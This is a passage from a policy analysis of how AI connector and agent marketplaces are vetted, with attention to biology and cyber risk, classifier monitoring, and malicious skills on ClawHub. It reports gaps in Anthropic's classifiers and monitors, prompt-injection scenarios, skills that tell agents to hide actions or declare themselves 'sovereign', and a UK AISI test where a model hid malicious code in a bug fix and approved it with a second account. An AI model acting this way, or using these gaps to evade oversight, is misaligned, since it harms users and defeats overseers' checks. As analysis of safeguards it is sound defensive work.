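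None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so a marketplace that took its list of catastrophic capabilities from Anthropic's policy would miss the area in which OpenAI declared its first Critical model. In practice, Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities, partly through the classifiers.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic described the basic design in October 2024, in plans that Anthropic (2026) includes in its policy history. Classifiers would examine the user's prompt and the model's answer. The answer classifier would update its score as the model wrote, so it could act before the response was complete. Slower monitoring would follow, in which a model that needed little compute would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. By May 2025, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among its safeguards, along with access controls,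 bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

To build the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules that separate permitted content from blocked content. It uses those rules to produce training data, trains the classifier, and tests whether the classifier still catches harmful requests. When the classifier detects a safeguarded task or a harmful output, Claude switches to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability.

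At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. It had found in its assessments that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and it preferred a high rate of false alarms to withholding the model from everyone. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now usually get through. Anthropic still blocks work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The directory has no rule against connectors for that research.

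### Do they read what connectors send?

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connectors, so text the user never typed, such as a tool result, can trigger a block.

When the biologist using the literature server asks why a cell line takes up a viral vector poorly, the question may trigger the biology classifier. If it doesn't, the methods section that the server returns might. By default, Claude then switches to Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back. The help page describes this change of model but doesn't mention disconnecting anything, so the server presumably keeps working with the less capable model, which has safeguards of its own.

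Some classifiers also react to a listing's text before any tool runs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a skill or tool description can cause a refusal if it asks the model to write out its private reasoning. This refusal category serves more to protect Anthropic's models from imitation than to protect the public from weapons, but it shows that Anthropic can apply a classifier to a listing's text whenever someone uses the listing.

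The documentation is less direct about tool calls, which are what the model sends to the connector. They very probably fall within the screening, since they are part of the model's output, which the classifiers are meant to check. But a refusal can arrive after the output has begun, and Anthropic doesn't promise that a classifier finishes before a call is sent. If another model takes over after a refusal, developers must discard any earlier calls to tools that run on their own side. For tools that run on Anthropic's servers, the guide explains how to treat calls that already had a result when the refusal came. A late refusal matters little for a literature search, but if a connector started a laboratory machine, the machine might already be running when the refusal arrived.

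Checking traffic has two advantages over checking listings. The classifiers check what a connector currently returns, even if its developer changed it after review. They should also cover connectors that users add by hand, since these use the same technology and feed text to the same model, although the help page doesn't mention them specifically.

Recognition is the harder part because a classifier that can process a protocol in plain English may extract much less information from an amino acid sequence returned by a design program or a list of machine settings. Life-science connectors that do more than retrieve text are therefore a more demanding test than the literature server.

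Harm can also be spread over many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the report of that name, notes that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because weapons projects and cyber campaigns may be visible only across several exchanges.

Anthropic also acts against users. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report by McPhillips, describes five cases in which people got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some may have been trying to make pathogens more dangerous. For legitimate scientists, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. With those safeguards, more of what a connector returns should reach the model, so Anthropic has to rely more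 on its vetting of the scientists, and it has no equivalent vetting for the biology tools they connect.

### Connectors and the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with risks assessed as of July 15. The 186-page report rates the risk from all four thresholds as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. Two detailed readings, the cybersecurity post and a longer one by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, do not mention Anthropic assessing third-party connectors, skills or marketplace agents, though both readers could have missed a brief passage. Connectors are not among the main threat models in Anthropic's report or its eight pathways to catastrophic sabotage.

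Those pathways include planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and a model copying itself out of Anthropic's control. Two others are sabotage at other AI developers and sabotage in major governments. A Claude agent in a ministry would probably need connected tools to do much damage, so connectors could matter a good deal to the government pathway, though Anthropic doesn't appear to treat them separately.

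In the report, "connector text" means the text a model writes between tool calls and is unrelated to the Connectors Directory. Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase much of this text so that competitors cannot easily train their own models on it.

A prompt injection scenario comes closer. Some agents have broad internet access and exemptions from the classifiers. An attacker could plant instructions where such an agent would read them, for example in a malicious connector, and make it work on a biological weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would help an attacker significantly. The cybersecurity post recounts the argument that anyone who could hijack these agents could also make them do ordinary work for free, which would be easier and profitable, yet no large scheme of this kind is known to have succeeded.

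That is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against hijacking by an attacker who needs only a few answers. Anthropic believes meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. Mowshowitz objects that a project may be stuck on one or two bottlenecks, which a single exchange could remove. If he is right, rare classifier failures matter more than Anthropic's argument implies.

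Anthropic pays much closer attention to tool use when its own staff use its models. It samples 25% of the prompts and responses in which a common coding agent might take a consequential action. It excludes steps without a tool call, reasoning that they cannot be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade someone.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows why access matters. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, took 17 of the 19 actions and ran without its normal safeguards. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it. Internet access seems to have been enough for these actions, without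 any specialised listing. Largely because of this test, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low.

The report also disclosed a long failure of the biology classifiers, which lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted only by their own employers, used the models during that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed the missing alerts. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with another model, which flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It still lowered its confidence in its February assessment, partly because similar gaps might exist elsewhere. A similar failure on Claude's public service would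 leave connector traffic without its main check for dangerous biology, and the directory's review would not replace that check.

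## Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce: marketplaces for agents built on many models

Anthropic can rely on its classifiers because the connectors in its directory are used by Claude models. Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce run marketplaces where other companies sell whole agents, and the seller often chooses the model. It may come from OpenAI, Anthropic or a smaller developer, or be an open-weight model running on the seller's own servers. That choice largely determines how capable the agent is and whose safeguards apply to it, so a marketplace would need to know which model an agent uses before judging its catastrophic risk.

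### Microsoft's certification policies

Microsoft (2024) applies the same general rules to agents as to ordinary business software, then adds rules for each type of product. The policies are dated August 2024 but cover Agent 365, which Microsoft announced more than a year later, so the company has evidently updated them since.

Microsoft's general rule on inappropriate content excludes products that facilitate harmful activities, encourage illegal ones, or might pose a "risk of harm to the safety, health, or comfort of any person". Read literally, this would exclude both an agent that helped with a biological weapon and one that explained how to rewire a lamp. Microsoft gives reviewers no scale for deciding how much harm is too much. The line on weapons, which also covers alcohol, tobacco and drugs, concerns "excessive or irresponsible use".

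Microsoft's general security rule protects the customer's systems. Sellers that handle card payments must meet the industry's data standard, and no product may run code on a user's machine that the user wouldn't expect from the listing. Sellers must also report suspected security incidents and vulnerabilities as early as they can.

For agents and apps that generate content with AI, Microsoft repeats the ban on harmful material and requires the seller to describe the AI functions before a customer acquires the product. Teams apps, and agents that grew out of them, must also let users report harmful output to the seller, who has to act on the reports in good time. Reporting works when a customer receives an offensive answer, but someone who asked for help with a pathogen and got it has no reason to report it.

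Microsoft sets further rules for agents for Copilot, its AI assistant. The manifest, a file that describes the agent to Copilot, may not contain phrases such as "ignore", "reset" or "new instructions". Microsoft also bans links, emojis and hidden characters from any text that could influence the model. An agent must get the user's explicit permission before it calls an MCP server, even if the tool only reads data.

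Microsoft restricts one ability based on who would use it. Teams apps and agents may not let US police departments use facial recognition to identify people. Microsoft could write a similar rule for a biological design tool or an automated hacking tool, but these policies don't include one.

The rules apply to two main kinds of agent. A declarative agent adds instructions, data and tools to Copilot and runs on the models Microsoft provides there. A custom engine agent uses its own model and control logic. Microsoft calls custom engine agents "the only architecture option" for uses that conflict with standard responsible-AI guidelines. Some of these uses are probably legitimate, such as analysing violent material for an investigation.

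Microsoft's marketplace requires a custom engine agent to include a bot that runs on a large language model, and each response must carry an AI label, citations and a feedback button. Microsoft doesn't require the seller to name the model or report how it was tested. Sellers thus have the most freedom over the model in custom engine agents, where Microsoft's standard safeguards probably provide the least protection.

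### The CityRanker example

Microsoft also checks declarative agents automatically for what it calls responsible AI, first when a developer publishes an agent or installs it directly, and again whenever the agent processes a user's prompt. Microsoft lists four reasons an agent may fail before publication: it encourages harmful actions, provokes arguments, tries to bypass guidelines or manipulate the model, or violates copyright. Harmful actions include those involving hate, violence, terrorism and hacking.

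Microsoft gives an example of an agent that fails its checks: CityRanker, a travel assistant that helps users find the best and worst cities to visit. Its description is harmless, and so is its first instruction, to rank cities by culture, economy, safety and environment. But the instructions also tell the agent to persuade users to avoid or hate the low-ranked cities, promote cities known for violent or extremist groups, and suggest that users join or support those groups. Microsoft rejects the agent with a message that it might encourage harmful actions. The developer can then edit the name, description or instructions and try again.

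If the developer deletes the passages about hatred and extremists, the agent should pass. It would still run on the same model, with the same knowledge of cities and extremist groups, so a person's chance of completing a harmful task with its help would hardly change. But the edit would stop the agent from steering users towards a violent group when they wanted holiday advice, which is the purpose of the check.

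An agent's instructions might tell it to help molecular biologists find out why a viral vector gives low yields and to suggest changes to the protocol. These instructions contain no hatred, violence or crime. With a weak model, the agent might provide nothing beyond what a textbook does, while a strong model with a good design tool could replace months of expert advice. The instructions are identical in both cases, so checking them can't show how capable the agent is.

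A malicious developer can also reword rejected instructions until they pass, since the rejection message shows what the problem was. The checks on each prompt are then more useful because they apply to what users request. This makes them more like Anthropic's classifiers than a marketplace review.

Microsoft's Security Store sells agents for Security Copilot, its assistant for security staff. Microsoft tests these agents for a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. They must plan steps and coordinate tools, and a simple wrapper around a prompt is considered "insufficient". Microsoft also scans the packages for malware and vulnerabilities and requires agents to pass responsible-AI tests.

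### Questionnaires and audits

Sellers of agents for Microsoft 365 must also complete a Publisher Attestation, a self-assessment that covers more than 80 factors in security, data handling and compliance. Most sellers finish it in an hour or less. Microsoft checks the answers for consistency and broken links but does not independently verify them. The attestation expires after a year.

The optional Microsoft 365 Certification is much more demanding. The seller has 14 days to submit documents about its systems and then 60 days to supply evidence for each security control. An independent company must carry out an annual penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in. If the seller has not had this testing done, Microsoft pays for up to 12 days of manual testing. An agent fails automatically if it requests more permissions than it needs, or if the seller lacks adequate patching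 or multi-factor authentication for administrators.

The certification's section on responsible AI relies on the seller's account of the agent, whereas the penetration testers find out for themselves what an intruder could do. An analyst reads the seller's answers alongside the agent's manifest to see how the agent interacts with Copilot and what it does on the customer's behalf. The analyst approves the section if the answers fit the agent's expected functions and either Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard or guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

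These audits address what a company would worry about before giving an agent access to its email, such as whether the agent could leak messages or someone could break into the seller's servers. *Securing AI apps and agents on Microsoft Marketplace*, by Colon (2026) of Microsoft, gives sellers similar advice. It draws on a list of threats from the security group OWASP that includes prompt injection, exposure of sensitive data, insecure integrations and "excessive agency".

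Excessive agency means that an agent has broader permissions or more scope to act than its owner intended. A typical case would be an agent that could delete a customer's files when it only needed to read them. This is the item closest to the loss of control that frontier frameworks address, though on a far smaller scale. Colon recommends limited permissions, monitoring for unexpected tool use, and a way to pause the agent. These measures would also help against a more dangerous agent.

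### What Amazon requires

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, added agents and tools to its marketplace in July 2025. According to AWS's *AI agent products*, buyers can either call an agent on the seller's servers or run it in their own AWS environment. In the second case, the seller supplies a container, which packages a program with the software it needs to run.

AWS sets detailed technical requirements for containers that run on AgentCore Runtime, its hosting service for agents. Each container must work on ARM64 processors and receive messages on port 8080. It must also offer one address that reports whether the agent is healthy and another that accepts a prompt and returns a response.

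An MCP server uses port 8000 and must be able to list its tools and run one on request. For agents that communicate with other agents, AWS specifies port 9000 and an "agent card" that lets other agents discover them. The hosting service passes messages to these containers unchanged.

To submit a container, the seller provides the image, documentation, usage examples, support contacts and prices. The seller does not have to identify the model or supply safety evaluations. An agent that looks up the weather and an agent that finds flaws in operating systems could meet the same requirements.

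The form for agents on the seller's own servers looked similar in July 2025. Clazar's *Listing AI agent products* (2025) describes its steps, from the product description and sign-in method to pricing, refunds and the countries of sale, and shows no field for the model. That October, AWS added a note about confirming that agents use reasoning models and can act autonomously, according to its *Document history*. So AWS, too, treats ability as a condition for entry, whereas in a frontier safety framework more autonomy is a reason for closer testing.

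AWS applies further rules to software as a service (SaaS), which the seller runs and customers use over the internet. These rules matter for agents because sellers list agents hosted on their own servers in much the same way. AWS reviews products when sellers submit them and keeps checking them afterwards. If a product needs access to the buyer's AWS account, the seller must request as few permissions as possible. Any container the seller installs in that account must pass a scan for critical vulnerabilities.

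On April 30, 2026, AWS added security policies for SaaS products that cover how sellers protect customers' data, find and fix vulnerabilities, and respond to security incidents. These policies make a seller safer to do business with, whether its agent writes marketing copy or designs proteins.

Rajan (2026), in *How to pass the AWS Marketplace security review*, describes in more detail the evidence AWS wants, including proof of encryption and access controls, a penetration test that covers the parts of the product behind the login page, and repairs or a dated repair plan for serious findings. Rajan's employer sells penetration tests, so Rajan may overstate how often AWS insists on one, but the topics listed fit the new policies well.

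AWS's enforcement process suits ordinary software flaws. When a scan finds a problem that could affect customers, AWS notifies the seller and allows a grace period for repairs. In some cases it makes a SaaS product unavailable to new subscribers until the seller fixes it. If the problem is a vulnerable software library, this gives existing customers time to update without losing a service they depend on. A grace period would make little sense for an agent that had just helped someone towards a mass-casualty attack, and AWS would presumably have to use its broader powers to remove a product or close an account.

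### Salesforce's security review

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, opened AgentExchange in March 2025 as a marketplace for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Sellers offer actions an agent can perform, prompt templates and ready-made agents. These products go through the security review that Salesforce developed for AppExchange, its older app store.

The seller first scans its code with Salesforce's analysis tool and tests any outside web services its product uses. It then submits the results, explains any findings it considers false alarms, and gives Salesforce a working test environment, where Salesforce's security team looks for ways to break in.

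A common reason for failure is code that doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see or change data. Products also fail if an attacker can alter their database queries or insert scripts into their pages, or if they expose passwords, use outdated libraries with known flaws or use unencrypted connections. The seller receives a report, fixes the problems and submits the product again.

Missing permission checks are a particular problem in an agent. Code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, can by default read fields that are hidden from the person using it, so the developer has to add the check. If a clerk asks a personnel agent for a colleague's start date, a carelessly written action might fetch the colleague's whole record, including salary, and the model could repeat it in the answer. The clerk might have needed some technical skill to reach the hidden field in an older app, but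 may only need to ask an agent for it.

The review is therefore well suited to the harm a Salesforce customer is most likely to suffer. But a package that connected an agent to a DNA design service could pass the review by respecting permissions, encrypting its connections and keeping its passwords out of the code.

Salesforce offers models from several developers and lets customers connect others. It has advertised agreements under which outside developers do not keep its customers' prompts. This protects business secrets, but it would hamper monitoring of stored conversations, a practice Anthropic is expanding.

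### Disclosure of the underlying model

The table sets out the main checks in the three marketplaces.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checks cover | Text of the agent, harmful output, functions and permissions; for certification, also the seller's security | Technical compatibility, software vulnerabilities, data protection and incident response | Code, outside web services and access to data |
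| Who carries them out | Automated systems and Microsoft staff; independent penetration testers for certification | AWS scanners and reviewers; sellers test their own containers | The seller, then Salesforce's security team |
| How often | At publication and, for declarative agents, on each prompt; attestation and certification every year | At submission, with continuing checks | Before listing, with later re-reviews |
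| Must the seller name the model? | No general requirement | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Must the seller supply evaluations of dangerous capabilities? | No | No | No |

A marketplace may still learn incidentally which company provides an agent's model. Microsoft's certification requires diagrams that show which third parties receive customer data, so an outside model provider should appear in them. Salesforce's reviewers would probably come across the provider among a product's outside web services. In both cases, the reviewer would see the company as a recipient of data and would have no reason to ask how capable its model was.

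AWS collects architecture diagrams from SaaS sellers who want a "deployed on AWS" label, but sellers don't have to name the individual services. One of AWS's own examples shows a generic machine-learning component. To earn the label, the seller must run the whole product on AWS, including almost all outside services that process the buyer's data. A seller that sent this data to a model hosted elsewhere would lose the label. This requirement gives AWS a reason to ask where the model runs, but not which model it is.

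Buyers don't necessarily learn more than reviewers do. AWS's *Discovering AI agents and tools* says listings show technical specifications, compliance certificates, customer ratings and prices, among other details. A seller may well advertise a famous model in the description, but that is a marketing decision.

A reviewer could learn quite a lot from the model's name alone. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited recent software flaws far more often than the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. A security agent with the same instructions and tools could therefore be far more dangerous with Astra than with Sol. A marketplace that knew the name could look up the developer's safety report, without running any tests of its own, and save closer review for agents that combine a highly rated model with specialised tools.

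Sellers would have two fair objections. Many agents send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and the mix may be a trade secret. A marketplace could address this by keeping the declaration confidential, as AWS already does with architecture diagrams. Sellers also replace models often, sometimes within weeks of a new release, so a declaration made at listing could soon be wrong. This problem is harder to solve, but Microsoft requires sellers of certified apps to report significant changes, and it could state explicitly that a new model counts as one.

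A model's name would also be less informative if the seller had trained the model further. Extra training can add skills or make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer's report would not cover the altered version. A useful declaration would therefore include the model's version, who hosts it, whether the seller has modified it, and whether the developer's safeguards are still in place.

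### The companies' own frontier frameworks

Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and both published frontier safety frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a name OpenAI later used for its own. In the 2025 version, Microsoft tracks three capabilities: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft first runs benchmarks as an early warning. Models that score well get a deeper assessment and a risk rating from low to critical.

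Microsoft's testers try to find the limits of what a model can do, partly by connecting it to the tools and plugins that most improve its performance. Microsoft therefore recognises that plugins can make a model more dangerous. But its testers use plugins to learn about the model, and the framework has no procedure for assessing agents that other companies sell in Microsoft's marketplace.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets three thresholds. A model reaches the first if its instructions would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the second if a moderately skilled attacker could use it to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It reaches the third if it could fully automate frontier model research and development. For the first two, Amazon counts only help beyond what other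 public research and tools provide.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards. The promise covers only models that Amazon develops, so it excludes a third-party agent on AWS Marketplace unless the agent uses one of those models. Even then, Amazon would have assessed the model, not the finished agent.

Salesforce appears to have no comparable framework. It has trained some models of its own, including small ones that specialise in calling tools, but it was not among the 16 companies that promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. It did sign the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, which included security testing for biological and cyber risks before release but set no capability thresholds. If an AgentExchange product uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that developer's framework covers the model. If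 the seller runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer's monitoring does not cover it, and Salesforce's review was not designed to make up for that gap.

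## Malicious listings in open registries and why reviewers look for them

Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce check products before offering them to customers. Several open registries for skills and MCP servers started with almost no checks, and within months attackers were using them to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from people who installed the listings. These thefts explain much of what reviewers now look for.

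### ClawHub in early 2026

ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that OpenClaw can execute commands, change files and send data over the network, so a bad skill can reach almost everything on the machine. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

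The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools, and 29 had names a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Their documentation looked professional but told the user to install something else first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners could not look inside. On a Mac it was a script to paste into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

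The other six skills used different methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but running a search also triggered a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Some of the newly counted skills were fake security scanners.

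Other counts differ widely. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand, because its authors did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged. They counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account, as attackers often do. The larger totals probably reflect many such copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came from a few large campaigns.

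### The fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face

In May 2026, attackers impersonated OpenAI on Hugging Face, which hosts models rather than agents. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the documentation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to run a file, which showed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

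The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names following one of two automatic patterns. The download figure is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, which HiddenLayer does not estimate.

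Hugging Face removed the repository, and HiddenLayer reports no wider change to the site's rules. The site already compared files with VirusTotal's database of known malware, but this check recognises only files already identified as malware. In this attack, the harmful command was on another site, where the attacker could replace it without changing the repository.

### Scans of skills and MCP servers

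Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, give the most careful account of how common malicious skills are. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored credentials or sending data to outside servers, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One actor had produced more than half of these, and the registries removed all 157.

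The true number is probably higher. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the sample was representative, the study missed roughly 80 attacks of this kind. Most of the rest contained triggers that did not fire within 60 seconds.

In the confirmed malicious skills, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in the file of written instructions and 8.5% were in executable code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them. Some skills included instructions for the agent to hide its actions from the user.

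Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, searched the instructions directly. A small language model picked out the five passages in each skill that drew most of its attention as instructions, and a stronger model judged whether any of them was malicious. Judging 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost about $34. The researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and found 131 malicious skills, 80 tools for security research or attack, and 27 false alarms, but could not classify the other 121.

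Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 were disguised as something useful, and 69 of those either stole credentials or installed malware. One was presented as a tool for preparing software for release, and it uploaded every password and key file in the project to "team shared storage".

Scans of MCP servers have mostly counted exploitable security flaws, which can be accidental. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) summarises two such scans. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and the other, a study of 67,057 registry entries, identified 833 vulnerable servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. Weak vetting adds to the problem. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that attackers could hijack 111 servers on the mcp.so registry by one method and 98 by another.

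### What ClawHub changed

In February 2026, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill published on ClawHub. A language model read each package in full and summarised its behaviour from a security perspective. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned everything daily. OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature.

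Attackers and researchers soon found other weaknesses in how marketplaces check skills. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR said the skill had reached 26,000 agents. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads.

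ClawHub also had a problem with listings whose names made them look official. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the problem in June. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a Chinese news brief, reports that 23 of 1,508 listings examined had such names, though there was no evidence of malicious code in them. According to the brief, ClawHub tightened its naming rules on June 17, removed the listings by June 19 and opened a process for disputes over brand names.

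False alarms are another problem. *Context Matters* (2026) found that ClawHub's automatic checks marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A user who sees warnings on nearly half of all listings will probably start to ignore them.

By November 2026, ClawHub was using a more elaborate audit that combined a scanner called SkillSpector, another from Tencent, and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. Combining them matters because SkillSpector caught only 13 of 65 malicious skills when Etteib and colleagues tested it. The audit mainly checks whether a listing's name, description, permissions and content fit together. It allows powerful behaviour that is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate".

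Each listing also receives a risk level based on the question "How much power is here?", assuming intended use. This is closer to a capability rating than anything in the criteria of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon or Salesforce. But power here means access to accounts, files, credentials and commands. A skill with expert instructions for a dangerous laboratory technique would need none of these, so it could receive the lowest rating.

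ClawHub's content rules have the same limit. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits unauthorised access, fraud, covert surveillance, impersonation and sexual content, among other things, but has no rule on biological weapons or other catastrophic capabilities. Users can report listings that break the rules. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide listings, ban publishers and, in some cases, act against an account automatically after a warning.

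### Why reviews focus on security

The most direct reason reviewers look for malicious listings is that such listings have already harmed marketplaces' customers. According to *Context Matters*, skill marketplaces introduced automatic scanning after reports of malicious skills, and OpenClaw mentioned known attacks on agent platforms when it announced its scans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft probably had similar motives, but this is an inference from their rules.

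Another inference is that marketplaces care more about these harms because the victims are customers. Someone who loses a cryptocurrency wallet after installing a skill knows whom to blame and can stop using the marketplace. Most victims of a biological attack would never have used the marketplace, and investigators might never connect the attack to a listing.

Malicious listings also leave traces that a scanner can find. Liu and colleagues saw their fake credentials leave the container. Etteib and colleagues found groups of skills by apparently unrelated authors that all contacted the same attacker's server. The trace is usually a mismatch between what a listing claims to do and what it does, though scanners still miss many attacks.

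A biology tool that makes a model more dangerous may do exactly what its listing says, so it would pass the check that exposes a fake weather tool. No marketplace has given this as its reason for leaving catastrophic capabilities out of its vetting, but it follows closely from how ClawHub describes its audit.

Reviewers could also borrow methods from older software marketplaces. Koi's researchers had already tracked attacks on package registries and browser extensions, and *MalSkillBench* found that most malicious skills on ClawHub did what malicious software packages have long done. Salesforce reused the security review from its app store. It is unclear whether marketplaces would assess dangerous capabilities if equally convenient methods existed.

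The evidence on liability and buyers' demands is weaker. Microsoft's publisher questionnaire covers things a corporate buyer would ask about. It is reasonable to infer that buyers' questions also influenced the rest of Microsoft's criteria, but Microsoft doesn't make that connection. Tenable, a security company with its own registry of agents, tells users that it does not "host, license, control, or modify" the listed agents and that only the publisher's licence governs their use. This suggests concern about legal responsibility but doesn't explain Tenable's choice of checks. Fear of liability could even discourage a marketplace from testing for dangerous capabilities, because approving a tool after such a test might make the marketplace look more responsible for later harm.

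Security researchers have mostly looked for the same harms that marketplaces look for, so their scans are weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are rare in listings. Etteib and colleagues call a skill malicious if it would harm the user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. They found five linked skills that could replicate themselves, and *MalSkillBench* describes skills that declared the agent "sovereign" and rewrote its prompt. Both cases somewhat resemble loss of control, but the researchers found them while looking for malware.

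### Attack tools on the CyberAgents Exchange

Etteib and colleagues put the 80 tools for security research or attack in a separate category, and these are harder to judge. An agent that breaks into computer systems can be safe for the person who runs it, which is why Liu and colleagues counted penetration-testing tools as benign. ClawHub accepts defensive security tools if they are "framed for authorized review", so acceptance depends heavily on how the publisher describes the tool.

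In August 2026, Tenable opened the CyberAgents Exchange, a free registry of agents, skills, MCP servers and multi-agent workflows for cybersecurity. Tenable stores only the listings' metadata, while the code stays in the contributors' public repositories. Every submission gets a basic review for overtly malicious, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour. On September 3, Tenable (2026) announced a deeper review, the Exchange Inspector, which it developed with OpenAI.

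Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a review process that Tenable planned to use, from September, on selected high-risk submissions. The reviewer ties the review to an exact version of the code and assesses whether its authors seem trustworthy. An automated scan then looks for exposed personal data, prompt injection and jailbreaks. In one example, the scan found a skill with an instruction written in invisible characters, which a model would read but a person would not see.

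OpenAI's models then examine the submission. The choice of model depends on what the submission does:

| Type of submission | Main concerns | Model used |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | Hidden commands, leaks of data, instructions that give the agent too much scope | A standard model |
| Code that mostly reads from documented services | Unsafe software dependencies, poor handling of passwords, excessive permissions, undisclosed connections | Daybreak Blue, for approved defenders |
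| Code that could serve defence or attack, such as network scanners | What the code actually does and whether it could cause damage | Daybreak Blue at first, then the more permissive Daybreak Red if needed |
| Tools made for attack | Whether the registry should accept the tool at all, then whether it is what it claims to be | Daybreak Red, after a policy decision |

Reviewers need the more permissive models because a standard model may refuse to explain attack code or may describe it only vaguely. Tenable warns reviewers not to treat a refusal as a clean result. If Daybreak Blue refuses to analyse part of a submission, the reviewer records the refusal, moves the submission to a higher class and uses Daybreak Red.

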